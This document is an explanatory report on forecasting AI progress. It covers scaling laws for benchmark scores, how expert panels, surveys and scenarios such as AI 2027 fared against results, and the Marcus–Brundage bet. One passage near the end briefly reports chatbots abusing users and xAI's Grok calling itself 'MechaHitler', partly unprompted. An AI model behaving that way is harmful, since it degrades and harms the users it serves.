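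In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of smaller Delphi models, a simpler method than Marin's. The largest model answered 25.9 percent of the questions correctly. The curve forecast about 13 percent when fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, and about 14 percent when fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Every model below 10^22 FLOP had scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, so the data gave almost no indication of where the curve would rise. The same weakness can also make forecasts too high. A curve fitted to the two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models forecast that a 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100 percent on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, but it scored 12 percent.

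Their remedy is to give the models hints. In the version that worked best on Delphi, a stronger model with the worked solution in front of it helps to choose each token, and the researchers vary its influence, H. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with H. Apart from an adjustable floor and ceiling, the fitted law is

score = σ(β₁ log C + β₂ H + β₃)

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The ratio of β₂ to β₁ shows how much compute a given amount of help is worth. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help. Fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, this law came within 3 points of 25.9 percent.

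The result is promising, but the researchers developed the method after the large model existed, so it isn't a registered forecast. The method also depends on averaging several copies of each small model, trained from different random starting points. When most sizes had only one copy, the average error across different sets of pilot runs rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

A two-step forecast without hints can also be very close. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes separate fits for 17 tasks, which together forecast a composite score called CORE. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.3837 and the real score was 0.3865. Averaging over many tasks probably helped, because errors on single tasks partly cancel.

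### Forecasts straight from compute

OpenAI's GPT-4 report contains the best-known forecast of a benchmark score. The company fitted a power law to the logarithm of HumanEval pass rates for smaller models, trained with a thousand times less compute than GPT-4, and GPT-4's result was close to the curve. OpenAI wrote that it had registered the forecast before training finished, although outsiders saw it only with the result. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models did. Performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

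Researchers at Apple have since tested much the same formula on twelve benchmarks. In Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the law is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, after a correction for guessing. If a model scores 10 percent and α is 0.2 (a value chosen here for illustration), ten times the compute gives 23 percent, a hundred times gives 40 percent and a thousand times gives 56 percent.

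The team fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then compared its forecasts with the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 points, with errors of 0.5 on SciQ (a set of school science questions), 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

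However, these forecasts extrapolated much less far than Marin's 300-fold loss forecast. The team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, so the direct law does not solve the problem that hints address. When the team trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so a fitted law applies only to the data mixture it was fitted on.

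### When the relation breaks

Scores on some tasks don't improve smoothly with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 of them. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to forecast or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores moved up and down in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences.

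In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did much better. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Loss is a good guide to ability mainly when the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that loss and ability correspond when the data are fixed, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) shows the same pattern among models of 14 to 600 million parameters, whose scores on each task fall on a single curve against held-out loss. The link is weak across unrelated models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18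 reasoning models on six hard tests and found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on web text and the scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Measures of how closely each model's predictions followed an expert's worked solution raised the correlation to 0.81.

Even with a perfect loss forecast, predictions of benchmark scores would have substantial error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the standard logistic curve to predict scores on 66 tasks from each model's true loss, and the predictions were off by 3.6 points on average. Errors were about four times higher on model families the curve had not been fitted to than on repeat runs of familiar ones.

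### The best score at a given budget

Because developers' methods differ so much, one approach is to estimate the best scores they achieve with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models should score below, given the pretraining compute of the model they were built on. It then fits the curve to models from one period and checks whether models from the next period stay below it.

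| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did it hold for later models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Less well, mainly in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 53.9% | No, later models beat it |
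| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of later models below the curve stayed within two points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, too many later models scored above the curve, and mathematics was again the main exception when the team tested another 2,400 models. Most of the gain in mathematics came from models with a lot of compute, which suggests that new methods and compute reinforced each other.

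These curves are of limited use for testing whether scaling continues. Zhang and colleagues compared them with later models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results show that the curves were stable over time, but not that they extend to larger training runs. Including compute also improved calibration only modestly. A flat line that ignored it had a calibration error of 3.6 percent on later models, compared with 2.2 percent for the S-shaped curve. A boundary describes the best of many training recipes, so one disappointing model can't refute it.

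### What a registered threshold could detect

A registered forecast of a larger run's score also needs an interval, and few of these methods supply one. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated intervals. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow even for extrapolated loss.

Hu's team trained a neural network on the records of 144 open training runs to forecast benchmark scores, with an interval for each forecast. It predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from those in the first 20 percent. Its average error was 2.0 points, and its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the true scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. But the team tested only classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, on models of at most 12 billion parameters. The method also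 needs scores from part of the run, so it can't produce a forecast before training starts.

A forecaster can instead build an interval from past errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, Apple's average error of 5.6 points on GSM8K implies an 80 percent interval of about 9 points on either side. In the earlier example, where ten times the compute should raise a score from 10 to 23 percent, the interval would run from 14 to 32 percent. A run with no improvement would score 10 percent, which is outside the interval, but a run would still score 16 percent if the exponent had halved, which is inside it. A registered score could therefore detect a complete stop but not a marked slowdown, which an accurate loss forecast would catch.

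The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In the first worked example, a halved exponent would leave the hundredfold run at 32 percent instead of 74, a gap too large for any reasonable interval to cover. If the smaller model already scored 96 percent, the law would predict a gain of only about 3 points from ten times the compute, and a wall would be almost impossible to detect. A forecaster should therefore pick a benchmark on which the larger model is likely to score near the middle of the curve. Picking one requires a good forecast to begin with, and the benchmark may be revised after the forecast is published.

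The registration must also specify how many attempts a model gets at each problem. More attempts raise the score, and Krajewski and colleagues found that the size of the increase depends on training compute.

Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Zhang's team looked for it by comparing scores on AIME 2025 with those on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. If the AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition should have done better on it than expected from their MATH-500 scores. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), and the team could not rule out modest contamination. All the models also came out after MATH-500, so leaks of its questions could have inflated the scores used for comparison.

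Post-training probably interferes with a test far more. Pretrained models already scored close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Registering a prediction for the pretrained model would isolate the effect of compute but leave out post-training, which produces much of the ability people argue about, while registering one for the released model would mix the two effects. In a separate fit by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 over the period their data covers, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of this may reflect longer training, which adds compute without adding parameters. Even so, changes in training methods with effects this large could easily hide a smaller-than-predicted gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

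## How have dated forecasts of AI capability turned out?

Most forecasting panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. People who follow the field closely came nearer to the results, and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Most of these forecasts named a date and a score or ability, but not the compute the model would use, so their record is weak evidence about why AI has improved, though good evidence about how fast.

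### Contests and expert panels

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on several AI benchmarks for each of the next four summers. For June 2022 they expected about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached about 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they expected 57 percent, but the best score was about 68 percent.

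A tournament held in 2022 produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 participants, some of them experts on the topics and others superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
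| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

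Across the 38 resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Only some of the questions were about AI, so the trend rule would not necessarily have predicted the benchmark scores.

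The institute now surveys a standing panel called LEAP, made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with the results up to October 2026. Todd writes about the prospects for AGI and joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
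| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | An interval that included the result | 5.7% |
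| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent.

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points. Benchmark scores follow S-shaped curves, and near the bottom of these curves, equal steps of progress multiply the score by about the same factor, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who expects a low score to gain two points a year will soon underestimate it by a wide margin.

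Mathematics surprised forecasters the most. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what it called a solution to one of them. Todd had given such an event a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He notes that nobody has formally validated the solution, which could take years. If the proof is wrong, the researchers' forecast may still be too late, but by less than it now seems.

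### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people in its yearly survey on AI progress to forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and other figures for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were not a neutral sample, since half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. It also reports how often their 80 percent intervals contained the result, which should be about 80 percent of the time if people judge their uncertainty well.

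| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
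| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, a much better record than the panels had. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, but those who did were well calibrated on benchmarks.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, however, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterward.

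Most LEAP panellists' forecasts were lower than Todd's 32 percent for the end of 2026. The survey's respondents had said 40 percent, even though they were predicting a year less far ahead. The difference may come from who answered. It may also come from the starting figure, because the survey quoted OpenAI's own result for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model, 18.7 percent.

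Respondents did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. A question about the level of risk OpenAI would assign to its models' powers of persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

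Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about AGI, because some don't think benchmarks measure progress toward it. A good record on benchmark questions is therefore weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with participants' views on long-term risks.

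AI Digest has since repeated the exercise with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites predictions of benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. He predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves as they worked and then act as agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo had forecast that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat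 people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is less favorable. It divides the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and judges 19 completely correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong, although the post's printed totals for the last two categories are each one lower. The share of claims judged completely correct fell as the forecast reached further ahead, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

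Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he wrongly expected the internet to split into ideological camps and AI to change many people's political views. Nardo's explanation is that trend lines exist for technical progress but not for political change. Such trend lines would help in forecasting benchmark scores, but many panelists failed to use the ones they had.

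Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough numerical predictions to grade, in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and at a pace of 0.65, the progress predicted for two years would take about three.

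"Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. One of the worst misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5 percent, and the best at the end of the year was still only 80.9 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

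The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as compute, benchmarks and revenue, and got 58 to 66 percent. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The plain average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. They preferred the lower figure because they were mainly uncertain about what abilities a given amount of compute would produce.

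Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 that raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. By then the group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its compute predictions for late 2025. This is defensible for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it removed the poor SWE-bench result. It also removed compute predictions that had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Some of the rise from 65 percent may be real acceleration, and some may come from the new selection. The group also acknowledged failed predictions, including one that China would have merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026.

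Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the same grading. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) presents it as a delay, with AGI now likely between 2029 and 2032. Those dates match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in February for the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone than AGI. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts available. He notes that it described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Both readings fit the grading, because progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted but faster than almost anyone else had forecast.

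### A sceptic's predictions

Sceptics seldom publish dated predictions, but *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is an exception. It accepts that scaling laws will hold for prediction error and predicts that pretraining will keep making progress. It doubts that lower prediction error will bring general intelligence, and so disputes the AGI claim and much of the ability claim.

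| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 will be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 was on GPT-4 | GPT-5 disappointed many users | Perhaps right, but the author named no measure |
| FrontierMath will probably be beaten by the end of 2025 | The best score was 40.7%, then 94% by September 2026 | Too fast, if "beaten" means solving most of the problems |
| Longer chains of reasoning will probably not lead to maths "being solved" | AI passed 90% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of open problems | Looks doubtful, but "solved" has no definition |
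| Reports of AI innovating by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Mathematicians have yet to validate OpenAI's largest claim | Open |
| Current methods will not lead to AGI, and language models will still be tools in the 2030s | – | Open |

Only one prediction had both a benchmark and a date, and it was too optimistic about AI even though its author was a sceptic. The author had hedged it by adding that the benchmark might survive for years, and also wrote that a solution to mathematics might invalidate the rest of the predictions. The author declined to say when the AI investment bubble would burst, on the grounds that the companies had enough money to keep up the hype for a very long time.

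In the comments, a reader asked what would change the author's mind, and the author pointed to a list. Another reader objected that anything that met the list would practically be AGI already. A third defended it, arguing that AI has often passed tests people once thought required general intelligence, so the remaining tests are necessarily close to AGI. If so, an honest sceptic may have no intermediate test to offer, and a forecast about AGI will stay unsettled until very late.

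### Why scoreboards disagree

Several websites grade public predictions about AI, and their results differ sharply from Todd's. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions, five of which had settled. The forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that failed were that deep learning would soon surpass radiologists, that AI would write 90 percent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year.

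The Ledger identifies its authors only as "we". They say they log the "loudest" predictions and have two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, verify the verdicts. Loud predictions mostly come from famous people who promise major advances soon. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and that their forecasts for six months ahead typically came true in six to 18 months. On the Ledger, a forecast is a miss even if the event happens only a few months late. The Ledger also omits the forecasts that were too low, because these were panel medians, which are rarely loud.

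Other collections cover different forecasters. *AI Prophecy Index* (2025) follows Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, researchers known for detailed arguments about rapid progress. *2025 in AI predictions* gathers remarks from across the internet and judges many of them false. For example, an anonymous user predicted that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2 percent.

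The date of scoring also biases the result. A forecast that AI will do something by 2025 can fail in 2025, while a forecast of the same event by 2035 stays open. Early scoring therefore tends to show that forecasters expected progress too soon. Numerical forecasts have the opposite bias, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong early, while one that is too high stays open until the deadline. For example, if a panel expects a score of 32 percent at the end of 2026 and a model reaches 40 percent a year early, the forecast has already proved too low. When Todd scored his own forecasts in October 2026, both of his clear misses were too low. The one forecast he thought might prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI developers by the end of the year, was not due for another two months.

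Partial credit can also change whether a forecasting record looks like a success or a failure. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent if partial hits get half credit. Giving half credit raises the score of "What 2026 Looks Like" from 54 to 67 percent.

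A hit rate also doesn't reflect how hard the predictions were. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one passage of AI 2027, about companies writing rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when they published it. Counting it as a success would raise their score without showing foresight. The 2022 tournament handled this better by comparing forecasters with a baseline that predicted no change, which scores well on easy questions.

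Vague wording leaves the grader to decide what a prediction meant. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that the technology would "do better than radiologists" within five years, and that people should therefore stop training radiologists. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans, which is what he forecast. "AI writes 90 percent of code" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to one company or to the whole world. According to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. One manager's remark about an unusual company would settle the forecast under the narrow reading but would be almost no evidence under the broad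 one.

Even careful forecasts can be hard to grade. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those in which chatbots had abused their users in 2023 and 2024, and a footnote limited this to behaviour users had not prompted. Then xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users wrote and partly by itself, and the forecasters could not say whether the incident counted. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario asked when its fictional models were supposed to come out, since the text and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates. The graph also contained an error. METR's time horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters' model should have produced.

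### Compute and the other causes of progress

When AI beats a forecast, it has improved faster than the forecaster expected. This is evidence against predictions that abilities would soon stop improving, and proponents of scaling often take it as support for their view. But none of the forecasts above includes an estimate of progress with less compute, so they can't show how much of the progress came from adding compute.

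It is hard to tell what caused the benchmark gains of 2025. The best score rose from 35 to 82 percent on Cybench and from 24.5 to 72.6 percent on OSWorld. Yet the AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company carried out a substantially larger training run that year than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February. The group is very unsure of this, because companies keep their compute secret. If the guess is right, the gains did not come from bigger single runs. They may still have come from compute, since companies were spending more on post-training, inference and experiments, or they may have come mostly from better data and methods, which made a large difference in Patel and Han's experiments with small models.

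In 2020, Cotra forecast when developers could afford enough compute to train a transformative AI system. Her forecast was much too slow, almost entirely because she underestimated progress in algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's review of her work, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate makes a given amount of compute 3.7 times as effective, and the real one 243 times.

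AI 2027 is unusual in forecasting both compute and ability. Compute mostly grew on schedule, but benchmark scores lagged. AI 2027 did not fit a scaling law to pilot runs, so the lag may only mean that it overestimated the returns to compute, though a sceptic could say that compute had improved ability less than expected.

Forecasters could instead ask a conditional question, such as whether a model would pass a given score if a company trained it with ten times GPT-4.5's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains a known flaw in such questions: the answer may reflect correlation rather than causation. People who ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election usually want to know the effect of the victory, but the two may be correlated for other reasons. A company that can afford ten times the compute will probably also have newer data and more researchers,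 which may improve its model. To isolate the effect of compute, someone has to train models with both amounts of compute using the same recipe, as Marin does when it forecasts loss.

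## What have critics and proponents staked on bets that are still open?

The best-known open bet on AI progress is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an independent AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Other people have open bets on the Turing test, economic growth, unemployment and a crash in the AI market. Most of these bets concern the AGI claim or its economic consequences, and none concerns the loss claim or mentions training compute.

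### The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

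A panel of judges will decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members, and their post names none. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They will mainly judge whether each task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost, for example $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had done it by then. This rule helps Brundage, because a company that could build a prize-worthy screenwriter may see no profit in doing so. But the judges may have to estimate what somebody could have built, which is harder than inspecting a result.

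The two men agreed that using a different system for each of the ten tasks would not count. They allow some tailoring, reasoning that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. The judges can also consider how general the successful systems are.

In a footnote, both men pledge to donate their stated sums whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he picks the charity. Each is therefore risking control over a donation and some reputation. They say they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money.

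### Marcus's earlier lists

Four of the ten tasks go back to a challenge Marcus made in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
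- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus had adapted the list from one he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis for someone working with Metaculus. Within a week, other people had raised the pot to $500,000 and Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, but Musk had not replied. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. He later challenged Musk again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, this time with a deadline at the end of 2025.

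For the bet with Brundage, Marcus kept every task from the 2022 bet except cooking. He and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. The other six tasks came from Marcus's later proposals, and three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. The new bet is therefore much harder for the AI side. AI must also complete eight of ten tasks instead of three of five, and the deadline is two years earlier.

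### The ten tasks in late 2026

The judges have no reason to rule before the end of 2027, so the last column is only a rough estimate.

| Task | Basis for a verdict | Standing in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers | Prepared questions, plus a judgement about humour | Probably near |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Prepared questions | Probably near or met |
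| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without made-up facts | Fact-checking, plus taste | Near, depending on how many errors the judges allow |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Play on games the judges choose | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Looking up each case, plus a lawyer's opinion | Near, depending on how many errors the judges allow |
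| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Testing, which can't prove that no bugs remain | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | Taste and reputation | Probably far |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Taste and reputation | Probably far |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Reputation, often years later | Disputed |
| Convert proofs into checkable form | Proof-checking software | Near |

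Whether AI has met the legal task in Marcus and Brundage's bet depends on whether one success is enough. A reader commenting on their post objected that anyone can get a single legal brief without invented cases by luck, which leaves the bet open to cherry-picking. The word "reliably" appears only in the novel and coding tasks. AI has probably done the legal task already if one clean brief counts, but that is much less certain if the judges require dozens in a row.

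Other readers found the coding task too vague. An operating system kernel is far harder to write than a blogging site, and 10,000 lines in one programming language can express far more than 10,000 in another. The film task is also open to interpretation, because people disagree about what some films mean. Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say", with considerations on each side, as a great answer about an ambiguous ending.

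The proof task has the most exact criterion. The system must convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas into machine-checkable form and get all 20 right. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that rely on theorems already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader could connect to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. That amount is still "TBA". AI tools such as OpenAI's Codex have already produced machine-checkable versions of proofs from research papers, but a perfect score is demanding. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of papers would pass only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), and a system would need to succeed on about 97 percent for an even chance.

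The books and screenplays have to be good enough to win prizes, but they don't have to win them. One reader suggested a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar works, and AI passes if they place its text among the award winners. Evidence on long creative work is thin. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checked whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel as good as an acclaimed one. The forecaster asked two AI models, and both answered that it clearly could not yet. This is weak evidence because AI models did the grading and because the bet lets people spend ten weeks on a task.

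The Nobel task may be the hardest to judge. Even if mathematicians validate OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a "scientific discovery". A reader proposed that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, could meet the criterion, but Marcus and Brundage require "little or no human involvement", and people did a great deal of the work on AlphaFold.

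### What the odds reveal

Betting odds set a minimum for each bettor's confidence. If one person stakes Y that an event will happen and another stakes N that it won't, both break even when the probability of the event is

p = Y / (Y + N)

Brundage stakes $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he breaks even if the chance that AI does eight tasks is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91 percent. If both men care only about the expected payoff, Brundage should accept the bet if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Marcus should accept if he thinks it is lower. Marcus could therefore think AI had a 90 percent chance of doing eight tasks and still expect a small gain.

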